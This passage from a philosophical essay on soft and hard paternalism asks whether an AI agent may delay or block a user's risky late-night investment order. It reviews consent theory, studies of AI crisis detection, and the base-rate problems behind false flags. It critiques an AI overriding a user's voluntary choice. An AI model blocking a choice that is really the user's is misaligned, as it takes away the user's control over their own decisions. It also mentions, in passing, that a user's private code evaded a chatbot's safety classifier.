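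The problem of Monday and Tuesday remains wherever the standard is set. Grill points out that if someone had slightly more information, or were slightly better able to decide, a clearly justified rescue could become a clearly unjustified one. Legal age limits also create sudden jumps, but they have practical advantages, such as being easy to apply. A moral theory that weighs liberty against a person's good doesn't need a sharp cutoff. Most people already weigh the two for young teenagers, whose liberty matters even though adults may sometimes coerce them for their own good, and Grill sees no reason to stop doing so for adults.

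Doctors face a similar problem when they assess whether a patient has the capacity to decide about treatment. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a risk-related standard in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They thought the standard should balance the patient's self-determination against the patient's well-being, because a finding of competence determines whether the patient or someone else will decide. Under this standard, if an operation is fairly safe and the patient will probably die without it, a doctor should require better understanding and reasoning from a patient who refuses than from one who agrees.

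Mark Wicclair objected in *Bioethics* in 1991 that this makes competence asymmetrical. A patient could be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, although both decisions seem to require the same abilities. If the difference is that the doctor thinks refusal is bad for the patient, a doctor who finds the patient incompetent seems to be judging the refusal rather than the patient's abilities. Buchanan and Brock accepted the asymmetry because they held that a judgement of competence should take the patient's well-being into account. A soft paternalist cannot accept it so easily, because Feinberg's case depends on first asking whether a choice is the person's own, without letting that person's good decide the answer.

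Some of the asymmetry is harmless. It takes more imagination to understand what losing $60,000 would mean than what losing $600 would, so a vague idea of the consequences may be enough for the small bet but not for the large one. An agent that asked the saver about life without the retirement fund would be testing how well the saver understands the loss. But this doesn't explain every case, because a person can fully understand the danger of a simple, deadly choice and yet be bewildered by a safe choice between two pension plans.

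The best reply is that others should be more certain that the chooser has the necessary ability when a choice is riskier, but should not require a higher level of ability. A doctor might accept a patient's agreement to an operation after a short conversation, but respond to a refusal by checking for depression, asking the patient to explain the likely result and coming back the next day. If the patient passes these checks, the refusal stands, however dangerous it is. The asymmetry is now in how carefully the doctor checks. A patient can pass without changing the decision, which is a good sign that the doctor is assessing the patient's ability and not the choice. If only agreeing to the operation would satisfy the doctor, the test is actually hard paternalism.

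This reply revises Feinberg, who asked for choices to be more voluntary, not just for more certainty that they are voluntary. It also helps less with Grill's walker, whose general abilities nobody doubts. Onlookers may stop her to tell her what they know about the bridge, but if she understands their evidence and still disagrees, they need a further argument that her mistake makes the choice nonvoluntary. An assessor who wants to be certain can always ask another question, and is checking honestly only if they can say in advance what answers would be good enough.

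### Chosen ignorance and irrelevant impairment

Jason Hanna argues that these difficulties cannot be repaired. In *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), he concludes that most antipaternalists need the distinction between hard and soft paternalism but that it is surprisingly difficult to draw. Andrew Cohen's review of *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna's book-length defense of paternalism from the same year, describes an example that Hanna took from Feinberg. Feinberg would not force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but he would let the state make them take a safety course before deciding for themselves. Hanna asks what justifies the course if a rider doesn't want to take it. If the justification is the rider's interests, the state is already overriding the rider's wishes for the rider's own good. If that isn't allowed, the compulsory course is hard paternalism, because it takes away the rider's liberty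 to decide the conditions under which to choose.

A soft paternalist can reply that until riders have taken the course, nobody knows whether they understand the danger, and that the course is a temporary way to find out. This works for a rider who has never thought about the danger, but is much less convincing for one who knows that motorcycles are dangerous and would rather not hear the details because they would spoil the ride. People sometimes prefer ignorance, although Mill thought that no buyer of poison could wish to remain unaware that it is poisonous. Some people refuse to learn the result of a genetic test, and the saver might ask not to see the odds of a failed trial.

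If choosing to remain ignorant makes the later choice voluntary, soft paternalists must let some people take grave risks they barely understand. If it does not, others may force unwanted facts on someone who has freely chosen to do without them. Separating a considered wish not to know from mere failure to look something up does not fully solve this problem, because even a person who accepts the general risk of not knowing has not agreed to every particular harm that may follow. A saver who declines to hear the odds may be prepared to lose some money without realizing that the whole fund could be lost.

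Impairment raises a different difficulty. Suppose the saver is exhausted at 1:30 a.m. but would place the same order after a good night's sleep. Exhaustion is on Feinberg's list of defects, but here it makes no difference to the choice. If the agent may block the order simply because the saver is exhausted, it may block something the saver would also want when rested. If exhaustion counts only when it explains the choice, the agent must work out what the saver would have chosen without it, and it can't know that just from seeing that the saver is typing badly.

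Hanna (2011), in *Paternalism and Impairment*, objects more broadly that all imprudent choices are impaired in some way, so a rule that allows interference with impaired choices threatens to allow nearly all beneficial interference. He applies similar reasoning to smoking in the later book, arguing that people who decide to smoke nearly always deliberate imperfectly or give too little attention to things they themselves value. He also finds no convincing reason why autonomy should not protect choices made in emotional distress. He suggests that we should probably accept hard paternalism, and with it the view that consequences alone can justify an intervention.

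How far this argument applies depends on what counts as an impairment. If giving too little weight to one's future health counts, calling a choice impaired is close to calling it unwise. Hanna has shown only that soft paternalism collapses when we define impairment that broadly. A soft paternalist can restrict the term to conditions that others can identify without evaluating the choice, such as drunkenness, a false belief or severe lack of sleep. This keeps the distinction but gives up some of its appeal, because soft paternalism would then not justify protecting people from many ordinary, regrettable choices they make while sober.

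Cohen is impressed by Hanna's arguments but thinks a reasonable person could still reject their conclusion. Some smokers would rather be free to smoke and suffer the consequences than have others stop them. They do not want cancer, but they want to lead their own lives and make their own mistakes. Cohen admits that respecting this preference may count against many policies that most liberals accept, including compulsory pension contributions and prescription drug laws. His reply therefore defends a right to choose without showing that Feinberg was correct about which choices the right covers.

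### Pope's seven conditions

If the boundary of voluntary choice is this hard to draw, one could stop relying on it and admit to overriding some voluntary choices. Pope defends that alternative in his dissertation. He thinks that one may limit a substantially autonomous person's liberty for that person's own good if, and only if, seven conditions hold:

1. There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold.
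2. The aim is to protect the person from significant harm.
3. The person's autonomy interest in the conduct is low, or it is high but irrational.
4. No morally preferable and less restrictive alternative, such as soft paternalism, would achieve the aim.
5. The restriction is very likely to work.
6. It prevents more harm than it causes.
7. It restricts the person no more than necessary.

Together these are fairly demanding. The red clothing law fits them well, because few people care deeply about the colour of a coat and being shot is a significant harm. Blocking the saver's order is much harder to justify. The saver has a great deal at stake in deciding what to do with a life's savings, so the agent would have to show that this interest is irrational. It would also need strong evidence that the block prevents more harm than it causes, but on the night before the trial result, nobody knows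 whether the drug works. If it does, the block may cost the saver a fortune.

Feinberg would have resisted the third condition most. To meet it, the intervener must judge how much a kind of conduct matters to a person's autonomy, and set aside a strong interest if it is irrational, even though the person is choosing autonomously. For a climber or a novelist, that comes close to deciding whether the goal is worth the sacrifice. Pope also has to answer the old objection that people are usually the best judges of their own good. He lists it, along with the danger of a slippery slope, among the four strongest objections to hard paternalism.

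Pope's approach still has an advantage over a stretched form of soft paternalism. A company that calls its midnight holds a check on voluntariness may never ask whether they prevent any losses, or whether a plain warning would work as well. If it admitted to overriding some voluntary choices, Pope's conditions would require it to answer both questions. An openly hard paternalist who met all seven conditions might well interfere less than a careless soft paternalist.

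### What people do when the chooser is informed

The philosophers disagree about whether it should matter that a person knows what he is doing, but in practice it matters to most people. Max Grossmann, who ran the experiment with the 25 boxes, tested this in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024). In two experiments, participants called Choice Architects could intervene in another person's choice, and Grossmann varied how much that person knew about the choice. Choice Architects intervened more than 60% less often when the decision-maker had full knowledge.

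Grossmann also found that people who intervened took the decision-maker's preferences into account if they knew them, but relied on their own to a similar extent. They were more likely to impose an option if it carried no risk. Most Choice Architects preferred decision-makers to be informed, but those who intervened were less likely to provide information.

The large fall in interventions suggests that Feinberg described something ordinary people care about, but a hard paternalist would predict it too. Informed people make fewer mistakes, so someone who cared only about results would usually have less reason to stop them. Separating the two explanations would require cases where informed people still make choices that seem clearly bad to the intervener. The interventions that remained despite full knowledge are harder to explain as soft paternalism, at least if nothing else made the choice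 less voluntary.

Knowledge is also only one part of voluntariness. The experiments did not test how people treat someone who is informed but drunk, frightened or exhausted, and a choice in a study is very different from a decision about retirement savings. Even a complete record of what people do would not show whether they are right to do it, since most people might interfere too readily or too rarely. But the interveners' reluctance to provide information makes it harder to defend them on soft paternalist grounds. If they stepped in because the decision-maker lacked information, they could have provided it.

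## Letting an AI judge whether a choice is voluntary enough

A bystander who holds a man back from an unsafe bridge can see whether he is staggering and hear how he answers. An AI agent that receives the saver's order at 1:30 a.m. has only text, a time stamp and whatever records the saver lets it open. From these it must estimate whether fatigue, ignorance, pressure or illness has made the order less voluntary than a $60,000 bet should be. The company behind the agent applies the same test to every customer, so even with a small error rate it could stop many people by mistake.

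### What an AI can observe

Text is most useful for detecting ignorance. If the saver writes that the drug company already sells three drugs, the agent can check this against the company's filings without guessing at the saver's state of mind.

Text is a poorer guide to what people feel or intend. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, collected what teenagers typed on their phones. Staff read 8,247 entries flagged by a purpose-built word list and found that only 53% were about suicide. Of those, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only about 15% seriously expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

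People also conceal things. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not react.

The time of day is some evidence of whether a choice is voluntary enough. Bloom and colleagues found that suicide-related language was most frequent between midnight and six in the morning. But an hour that is unusual for most people may be normal for the saver, and the agent needs a longer record of the saver's activity to tell.

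Longer records can also be hard to interpret. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers people's motives from several days of computer use. They point out that the same observation can support different conclusions. Someone who juggles administrative tasks may be overcommitted if she has also volunteered for extra work, but may be procrastinating if she has left important tasks unfinished. Raters gave the system's inferences an average accuracy score of 1.30 on a scale from −3 to 3. That may be accurate enough for suggesting a change to someone's calendar, but it is weak evidence for withholding their money.

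Sensors can give more direct evidence of a person's physical condition. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, imagines a car that detects when a driver is too tired or drunk to drive safely and will not start. This also protects other people, so paternalism is not the only justification for it. A watch that reports the saver's sleep would lack this second justification. It also would not settle whether tiredness explains the choice, a question raised in the previous section.

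Nearly everything an agent might notice about the saver has an innocent explanation as well:

| What the agent observes | Defect it may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agitated messages in ten minutes | Agitation | Excitement about a plan the saver made weeks ago |
| An order at 1:30 a.m. | Fatigue | Night shifts |
| Four hours of sleep on the saver's watch | Fatigue | The saver always sleeps four hours |
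| A sudden change in writing style | Someone else is dictating | The saver pasted in text from a newsletter |
| A false statement about the company | Ignorance | A slip that has no bearing on the decision |
| Twenty similar bets this month | Compulsion | A settled taste for risk |

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI should assess a person's situation rather than label the person as vulnerable. Signs of trouble with a decision include handing consequential choices to the AI, looking only for confirmation, and hints that someone is applying pressure. Unlike a label, such an assessment lapses when the situation ends and doesn't give others an excuse to ignore what the person says. The paper makes a partial exception for children, because the risks that matter most to them may never show up in a conversation. This approach fits well with Feinberg's focus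 on whether a particular choice is voluntary, since the saver could be unfit to decide at 1:30 but fit at nine.

### How well models assess capacity and detect crises

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more direct tests of capacity assessment by AI. It used the files of 234 adults in Türkiye whom courts had sent for assessment. In each case, a board of three medical specialists had recommended full guardianship, a lesser or different measure, or no guardianship. The researchers gave three language models the relevant law and a short, anonymous description of each case that left out the board's conclusion.

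The models' recommendations matched the board's in 79.5% to 86.3% of cases, but a program that recommended full guardianship for everybody would have matched in 66%. Of the 34 people for whom the board recommended no guardianship, each model would have restricted between one and three.

The models did worst with 27 people whom the board had placed under guardianship using an article of the civil code that covers old age, disability and serious illness. Guardianship under this article depends on the person's request. Each model matched the board in only six to eight of these cases and mostly recommended full guardianship instead. The descriptions did not include whether the person had asked for a guardian, so the models lacked a legally decisive fact. An agent could be in a similar position if it knew a lot about the saver's condition but little about what the saver wanted.

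When the researchers repeated the test a month later, the models gave the same answer in 94% to 97% of cases, so asking them again would have corrected few of their mistakes. The test used the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But it was easier than the saver's case in one respect, because specialists had already examined each person and written down what they found.

Models can be more cautious than people when evidence is missing. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated psychiatric interviews. The models read transcripts, and the clinicians watched the full recordings. The best models outperformed 64% of the clinicians. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there, while the models more often marked a symptom as impossible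 to assess. A soft paternalist should welcome this caution, as long as an uncertain agent asks a question or places the order instead of blocking it.

There is much more research on detecting crises. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes Ash, had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing how a language model had classified them. The clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model flagged all six, along with five others. In Bloom and colleagues' study, human raters labelled 749 of 171,468 phone entries as being about suicide. GPT-4o mini flagged 86% of these, but only 36% of the entries it flagged had that label.

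A prompt's wording can change which kind of error a model makes. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* reports a test on 100 transcripts from a German youth helpline. Without worked examples in the prompt, a model identified 93% of the low-risk cases but correctly excluded only 49% of the others. With a few examples, the figures were 50% and 92%. The two rates averaged 71% with either prompt, so neither was simply better, and whoever wrote the prompt was in effect deciding how many false alarms to accept.

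Predicting what someone will do is much harder than recognising what they are writing about. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites an analysis of 17 machine-learning models for predicting deaths by suicide. For most of these models, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide. The review also cites evidence that chatbots rate the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. This pattern is bad for Feinberg's purposes because he wanted the closest scrutiny where the danger is gravest.

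These crisis studies measured whether text concerned suicide or self-harm, or how serious the risk was, but none measured whether a choice was voluntary. Feinberg eventually treated even an intention to die as a reason to check whether the choice is voluntary, not as evidence that it isn't. An agent with a perfect crisis detector would therefore know only when to check, and would still have to determine whether the choice was voluntary.

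### What deployed systems do after a flag

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change materially. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, so if the first rate still holds, that is about 1.5 million people a week.

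When ChatGPT detects distress, it usually responds mildly. It may suggest a crisis line or professional help, and OpenAI's software may pass the conversation to a model that the company considers safer. ChatGPT may also suggest a break after a long session. It refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, but the other measures leave users free to do what they want.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that goes further by alerting somebody else. An adult user can nominate one other adult, who must accept the role. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify this person and suggests ways to get in touch with them first. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying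 that suicide or self-harm came up, without any of the conversation.

*Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, includes a sample message stating that the system may have misread the user. The page also states that the feature is not an emergency service. The trusted contact normally decides whether to call for help, but OpenAI reserves the right to share information about the arrangement with authorities when the law or safety requires it.

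This design is fairly careful because the user agrees in advance and learns of the flag, and a person checks it. But it protects only people who have set it up. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up might be difficult for someone already in crisis.

Age prediction works without the user's agreement. OpenAI's software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age, hours of activity, conversation topics and any age the user has given. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the system automatically puts users it takes for minors into a more restricted version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that adults can correct a mistake by taking a selfie for an outside verification service, so they must give up some privacy to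 regain the ordinary version.

The software also misses people it should catch. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American group Common Sense Media, tested the teenage version before and after its launch in August 2026. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that test accounts registered to adults never switched to it, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Parents can receive alerts about a teenager in danger, but the testers received none from more than a dozen new accounts on which they explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of such conversations. If the alerts do depend on a long history, they will tend to miss sudden crises, when checking is most urgent.

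Supportiv is an American service in which small groups of strangers support each other in live chats, with a human moderator present from the start. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, all current or former employees of the company, studied 169,181 of these chats in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026). When the software flags a user as a possible suicide risk, a moderator asks them directly, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" Moderators followed up an average of 71 seconds after the alert. The user's answer largely determines what happens next, and anyone who says yes, or cannot confirm that they are safe, gets a screen with links to crisis services.

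Online gambling companies look for loss of control over betting, which is closer to the saver's situation. Under rules Britain's Gambling Commission announced in 2022, licensed operators must monitor signs such as how much customers spend, how long they play and how their betting changes. Operators must respond automatically to strong signs of harm, with anything from a message to closing the account. Staff must then review how the automatic process worked in each case, and the customer must be able to contest the decision. The rules cover harm from gambling whether or not the customer gambles voluntarily, so a customer who knowingly loses more than is wise could face a restriction that a soft paternalist would reject.

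### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of the choices an agent sees are not voluntary enough. The figure is the one OpenAI gives for suicidal planning, used here because nobody has measured how common nonvoluntary choices are. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of these choices and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Out of 100,000 choices, 150 are nonvoluntary, and the detector catches 135 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,850 voluntary choices, or about 1,000. So only 135 of its roughly 1,130 flags, about 12%, are correct. Because voluntary choices are so much more common, most of the detector's flags are wrong even though it misjudges few people overall.

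OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its figures, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Published studies of crisis detection show a similar pattern. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that 87.5% of its filter's suicide flags were correct, but about one in seven of the test conversations involved suicide.

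| Setting | Share of real cases | Real cases caught | Other cases wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set for the crisis filter | About 14% | 97% | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Random sample of Ash conversations | 1% | 6 of 6 | 0.8% | 55% |
| Teenagers' phone entries, GPT-4o mini | 0.44% | 86% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Invented example | 0.15% | 90% | 1% | 12% |

The crisis filter has the highest share of correct flags even though it also flags the largest share of cases that should not be flagged. If its error rates stayed the same but only 0.15% of cases were real crises, about 6% of its flags would be correct. A company that quotes results from a test set full of crises may therefore give a very misleading picture of how the filter will work for its customers.

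Better detectors would help, but only if they were much more accurate. For half the flags in the invented example to be right, a detector that catches 90% of nonvoluntary choices could wrongly flag only about one in 740 voluntary ones.

### When a flag is enough to stop someone

A flag that is probably wrong may still justify action if the stakes are high enough. Let p be the probability that a flagged choice is nonvoluntary, B the harm that stopping it would prevent, and C the wrong done by stopping a voluntary choice. For simplicity, assume that B is the same for everyone and that stopping a nonvoluntary choice wrongs nobody.

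A soft paternalist counts the averted harm only if the person did not choose it voluntarily. The expected benefit of stopping the choice is then pB, and the expected wrong is (1 − p)C. The agent should intervene when

pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as B > C × (1 − p)/p.

A hard paternalist counts the averted harm for everyone. The expected benefit is pB + (1 − p)B, which is just B, so the agent should intervene when

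B > (1 − p)C.

In the invented example, p is 0.12, so B must be more than about 7.3 times C under the soft rule and more than 0.88 times C under the hard rule.

| Harm averted by stopping the choice | Soft rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C | Allow | Allow |
| Three times C | Allow | Stop |
| Ten times C | Stop | Stop |

When the harm is ten times C, both rules stop everyone the detector flags, and 88% of those people chose voluntarily. The soft paternalist regards stopping this 88% as a mistake, whereas the hard paternalist thinks most of them are better off. The customers would see no difference, because either way the agent has refused to carry out a decision that was really theirs.

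The two rules still treat unflagged people very differently. In the example, only 15 of nearly 99,000 unflagged choices are nonvoluntary, so the soft rule would not stop unflagged choices unless B were about 6,600 times C. The hard rule would stop them once B roughly equaled C. Soft paternalism therefore still protects most people from intervention when the stakes are high, but it no longer differs from the hard rule for those who happen to look impaired, such as people who work at night, make dark jokes or write in agitated bursts.

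High stakes don't always favour stopping someone, because C can rise along with B. Preventing someone from deciding what to do with their life savings is a greater wrong than preventing a $600 bet. The saver's possible winnings also reduce B. The soft rule is most likely to permit blocking a choice when the harm is death or something close to it.

Feinberg would probably have objected to the whole calculation. In 1986 he held that nobody may weigh a person's sovereignty against that person's own good. The weighing here is arguably worse, because people whose choices were voluntary lose control of their decisions so that the agent can protect other people, whose choices were not. He might say that the benefit to 12 people in every 100 does not cancel the right of the other 88 to go ahead.

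Any detector of nonvoluntary choices will make some mistakes. To avoid ever stopping a voluntary choice, it would in practice have to stop almost nothing, and to catch every nonvoluntary one, it would have to stop almost everybody. Any threshold between these extremes trades one kind of mistake for the other, even if nobody writes down values for B and C. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company was adjusting its thresholds because its classifier had underestimated the severity of some content. Such an adjustment usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

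Feinberg's own examples also allow for some mistakes. If anyone may grab a man who is about to chop off his hand, someone will occasionally grab a man who has thought it through. Feinberg could reply that grabbing him is only a temporary interference. Before allowing lasting interference, he could require a minimum probability, perhaps 95%, that the choice is not voluntary enough, however great the harm. This would still allow up to one mistake in 20, but high stakes could not make up for weak evidence. A flag that is right 12% of the time would then never justify a lasting block, though it might justify asking the person a question.

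### Pausing to ask

Asking a voluntary chooser a short question wrongs them much less than blocking their choice. Suppose the agent holds the saver's order for one minute and asks what will happen to the money if the trial fails. If this is a hundredth as bad for a voluntary chooser as blocking the order, the soft rule permits it once the harm averted exceeds about 0.07 times C, compared with 7.3 times C for blocking. If the question prevents the harm only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 0.15 times C, which is still low.

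The question also provides better evidence. Suppose, in the invented example, that 80% of the nonvoluntary choosers and 10% of the voluntary ones cannot give a sensible answer. About 108 nonvoluntary and 100 voluntary choosers would then remain under suspicion, so p would rise from 0.12 to about 0.52. The other 900 voluntary choosers would each have lost a minute. But 27 nonvoluntary choosers would also pass and carry on, perhaps because a person with a compulsion to gamble can still explain the odds well.

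*aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes an AI system for checking the safety of mental-health chatbots, argues that a false alarm only makes a person take a second look, while a miss means losing what the screening is meant to protect. That supports a low threshold for a second look, but not for alerting the saver's sister, because the agent cannot make her forget a mistaken message. An agent therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of response, since a flag strong enough to justify asking a question may be far too weak to justify anything else.

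Repeated questions can make a choice harder to carry out and eventually block it. If the saver explains at 1:31 that the whole fund may be lost and still wants the shares, asking again at 1:40 and 1:50 is unlikely to reveal much. The saver may give up out of irritation, and the agent may wrongly record this as a change of mind. A second pause needs a new reason, such as a message suggesting that somebody else is giving the saver instructions.

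Pauses also add up across separate choices. Someone who places 20 orders a month, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has about a 91% chance of at least one false flag in a year. That is tolerable if it means answering a single question, but these errors fall repeatedly on the same people. A saver who works nights might have to answer a question about nearly every order, and so be continually restricted for behavior that is normal for them.

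An agent can avoid much of this by remembering what it learns from the answers. Once the saver has explained the night shifts, the agent should no longer treat 1:30 a.m. as a sign of fatigue. It should also drop its suspicion when the situation that caused it ends, as Xu and colleagues recommend for assessments of vulnerability. They also note that users learn which disclosures trigger restrictions. If admitting to exhaustion always leads to a delay, the saver will probably stop mentioning it, and the agent will have even less information the next time.

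## Approval that comes after the intervention

An agent that cannot tell whether the saver's order is voluntary may still be fairly sure how the saver will feel the next morning about a delay. If it expects the saver to be glad of the delay, it might treat that as permission. This expected approval is called future-oriented consent, and approval that the person actually gives afterwards is called subsequent consent.

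### The parent's wager

Dworkin's 1972 essay introduced the idea using the example of children. Parents restrict them because children find it hard to wait for what they want and have a poor grasp of their own interests. Dworkin compared this to a wager that the child will later recognise the restrictions as wise, so their justification depends on what the child will come to welcome. He meant this to limit parents' power, since it doesn't justify a rule that the child will never see the point of.

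Dworkin was wary of making the same bet on adults. Some idealist philosophers had argued that adults share many of children's failings, so anyone who coerces them for their own good is only doing what they would do if fully rational, and is not really opposing their will. Dworkin saw no benefit in disguising interference this way. But he came close to making the bet when he discussed a driver who knows the risks but finds seat belts too much trouble. After a serious crash, this man would admit that the inconvenience had not been so bad. Dworkin noticed that this reasoning relies on predicting the driver's future values as well as his injuries, and that people are more reluctant to accept interference on such grounds. His own account of paternalism towards adults relied mainly on what fully rational people would agree to.

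Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on consent that people actually give. Simplified, her argument runs:

1. Coercing people for their own good appears to violate their right not to be interfered with.
2. People can give up this right by consenting.
3. They can consent after the interference as well as before it.
4. So the interference is justified if the person consented beforehand, consents afterwards, or is disposed to consent afterwards.

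Carter's full condition, part of which Van De Veer (1979) quotes in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, also covers anyone disposed to consent if asked or on receiving a relevant piece of information. The saver could therefore meet it without ever mentioning the delay, as long as they would approve on hearing that the trial had failed. This means the theory doesn't depend on whether anybody remembers to ask, but it also makes Carter's "actual" consent rather close to hypothetical consent.

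### Whether consent can work backwards

Van De Veer attacked the third step, arguing that people keep a waivable right until they waive it. Someone who is interfered with on Monday and approves only on Tuesday still had the right on Monday, so the interference violated it, and Tuesday's approval can't change that. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could do so, and asked whether Carter's argument required causes that work backwards in time.

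Gunderson (2008) raises a related objection in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*. He argues that consent has to come first because it allows others to do what they otherwise may not. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff, someone steals your property and you later approve, but your approval does not turn the theft into borrowing. Rights would protect people very poorly if others could violate them first and then wait to see whether the victim consented. Gunderson thinks that what looks like consent after the fact is something like approval or forgiveness.

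By 2009 most philosophers considered the idea dead. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tried to revive it with an argument from parity:

1. Consent given beforehand can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible.
2. Its force comes from the person's not minding the act, in the sense of giving up any right to press charges or demand compensation.
3. A person can have the same attitude after the act.
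4. The objections to later consent either apply equally to earlier consent or defeat neither.
5. So later consent can also make an act permissible.

The second premise distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. Once you find out, you can be glad the prankster threw it and still demand money for your ruined belongings. In Chwang's example of real subsequent consent, a graduate student cited a draft of his paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had not wanted the student to cite it, but he didn't mind.

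On the fourth premise, Van De Veer had objected that lightning or a car might kill the person before they approved, which would make the morality of the interference depend on chance. Chwang replied that prior consent is also subject to chance. Someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient who refused an operation had agreed to it. If rightness depends on the facts, the surgeon acts wrongly through bad luck, yet nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. If rightness depends instead on reasonable expectations, the surgeon does nothing wrong, and neither does a rescuer whose beneficiary dies before approving.

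This answers the lightning example but does much less to answer Gunderson. A person can let others go ahead by consenting beforehand, or tell them to stop by refusing, but approval the next morning comes too late to do either. Chwang compares relying on later approval to a bank lending money today because the customer will repay it later, but a bank may lend its own money even to someone who will never repay it.

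### Three claims that are easy to confuse

One problem is that "she'll thank me later" can mean at least three things. If the agent holds the saver's order overnight and a car kills her before breakfast, the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

| Claim | What settles it | If the saver dies before breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected approval justifies the delay beforehand | The agent's evidence at 1:30 a.m. | The delay was still justified |
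| Actual approval makes the delay right afterwards | What the saver later thinks | No approval ever comes to make it right |
| Approval only waives the complaint | Whether the saver later lets the matter drop | The saver has waived nothing, and whether the delay was right is a separate question |

Dworkin's wager is closest to the claim about expected approval, and Carter's theory to the claim about actual approval. Gunderson could accept that approval waives a complaint and reject the rest. Chwang defines consent in terms of this waiver, then argues that consent can make an act permissible, whether one judges acts by the facts or by reasonable expectations. This is a bigger step than he suggests. A customer who decides not to sue a broker over an unauthorised trade may still think the broker behaved badly, and may just not want to spend time on a lawsuit.

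### The surgeon who predicts correctly

*Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) argues that people must always be able to revoke consent to what others do to their bodies, and it includes an example that tests all three claims. A patient with a broken nose agrees to an operation to restore its function but clearly refuses the cosmetic work the surgeon also offers. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting which patients will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up, loves his new nose, says he would have agreed if he had known how it would look, and does not press charges.

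The surgeon had good reason to expect the patient's approval, and the patient was delighted afterwards. Sun still thinks that the surgeon seriously wronged the patient, and it is hard to disagree. If he did, neither well-founded expectations of approval nor actual approval is enough to justify an intervention. Only the claim about waiving a complaint fits the case well, since the patient can let the matter drop without making the surgeon's conduct acceptable.

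Chwang could answer that the patient is merely grateful, and that gratitude isn't consent. Sun therefore changes the example so that the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years no longer minds. On Chwang's account he has consented, so the surgeon did not act wrongly, which Sun finds implausible. On the factual version of the account, whether the surgeon acted rightly could remain open for years while the patient's anger faded.

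Chwang could also reply by extending to surgery the special rules he applies to sex, under which a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time. He uses these rules to explain why a man who has sex with an unwilling partner commits rape even if he correctly expects that she won't mind afterwards. Sun limits her argument to the body and thinks consent about property may work differently, so her example does not automatically show that an agent is wrong to delay a share order.

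The surgeon's act seems to be wrong because a competent patient had considered the question and answered it. A saver who has told the agent to place the order without delay has answered too. The man at Mill's unsafe bridge, by contrast, has not refused interference. Chwang thinks expected consent explains rather nicely why an officer may seize him. It probably does, but soft paternalists can already explain this by his ignorance of the danger, without needing his approval. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if the man later condemns the interference, that makes any further interference wrong but not the original one, as long as nobody knew at the time that he would object.

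The agent is also much less able than the surgeon to predict approval. The saver will probably be grateful for the delay if the drug fails and furious if it works. If the agent gives the trial a 70% chance of failing, it will therefore expect approval with roughly that probability, so its prediction about the saver's feelings just restates its forecast about the drug. Soft paternalism does not allow an agent to replace the saver's forecast with its own, even if the agent calls the result "consent".

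### Young smokers and their older selves

Predictions about values can be more reliable than predictions about drug trials. Arneson imagines young adults who choose to start smoking because it suits their self-image. They know that older people tend to regret having started, because older people care more about health and less about looking stylish. We can add that their older selves would be grateful to anyone who had stopped them.

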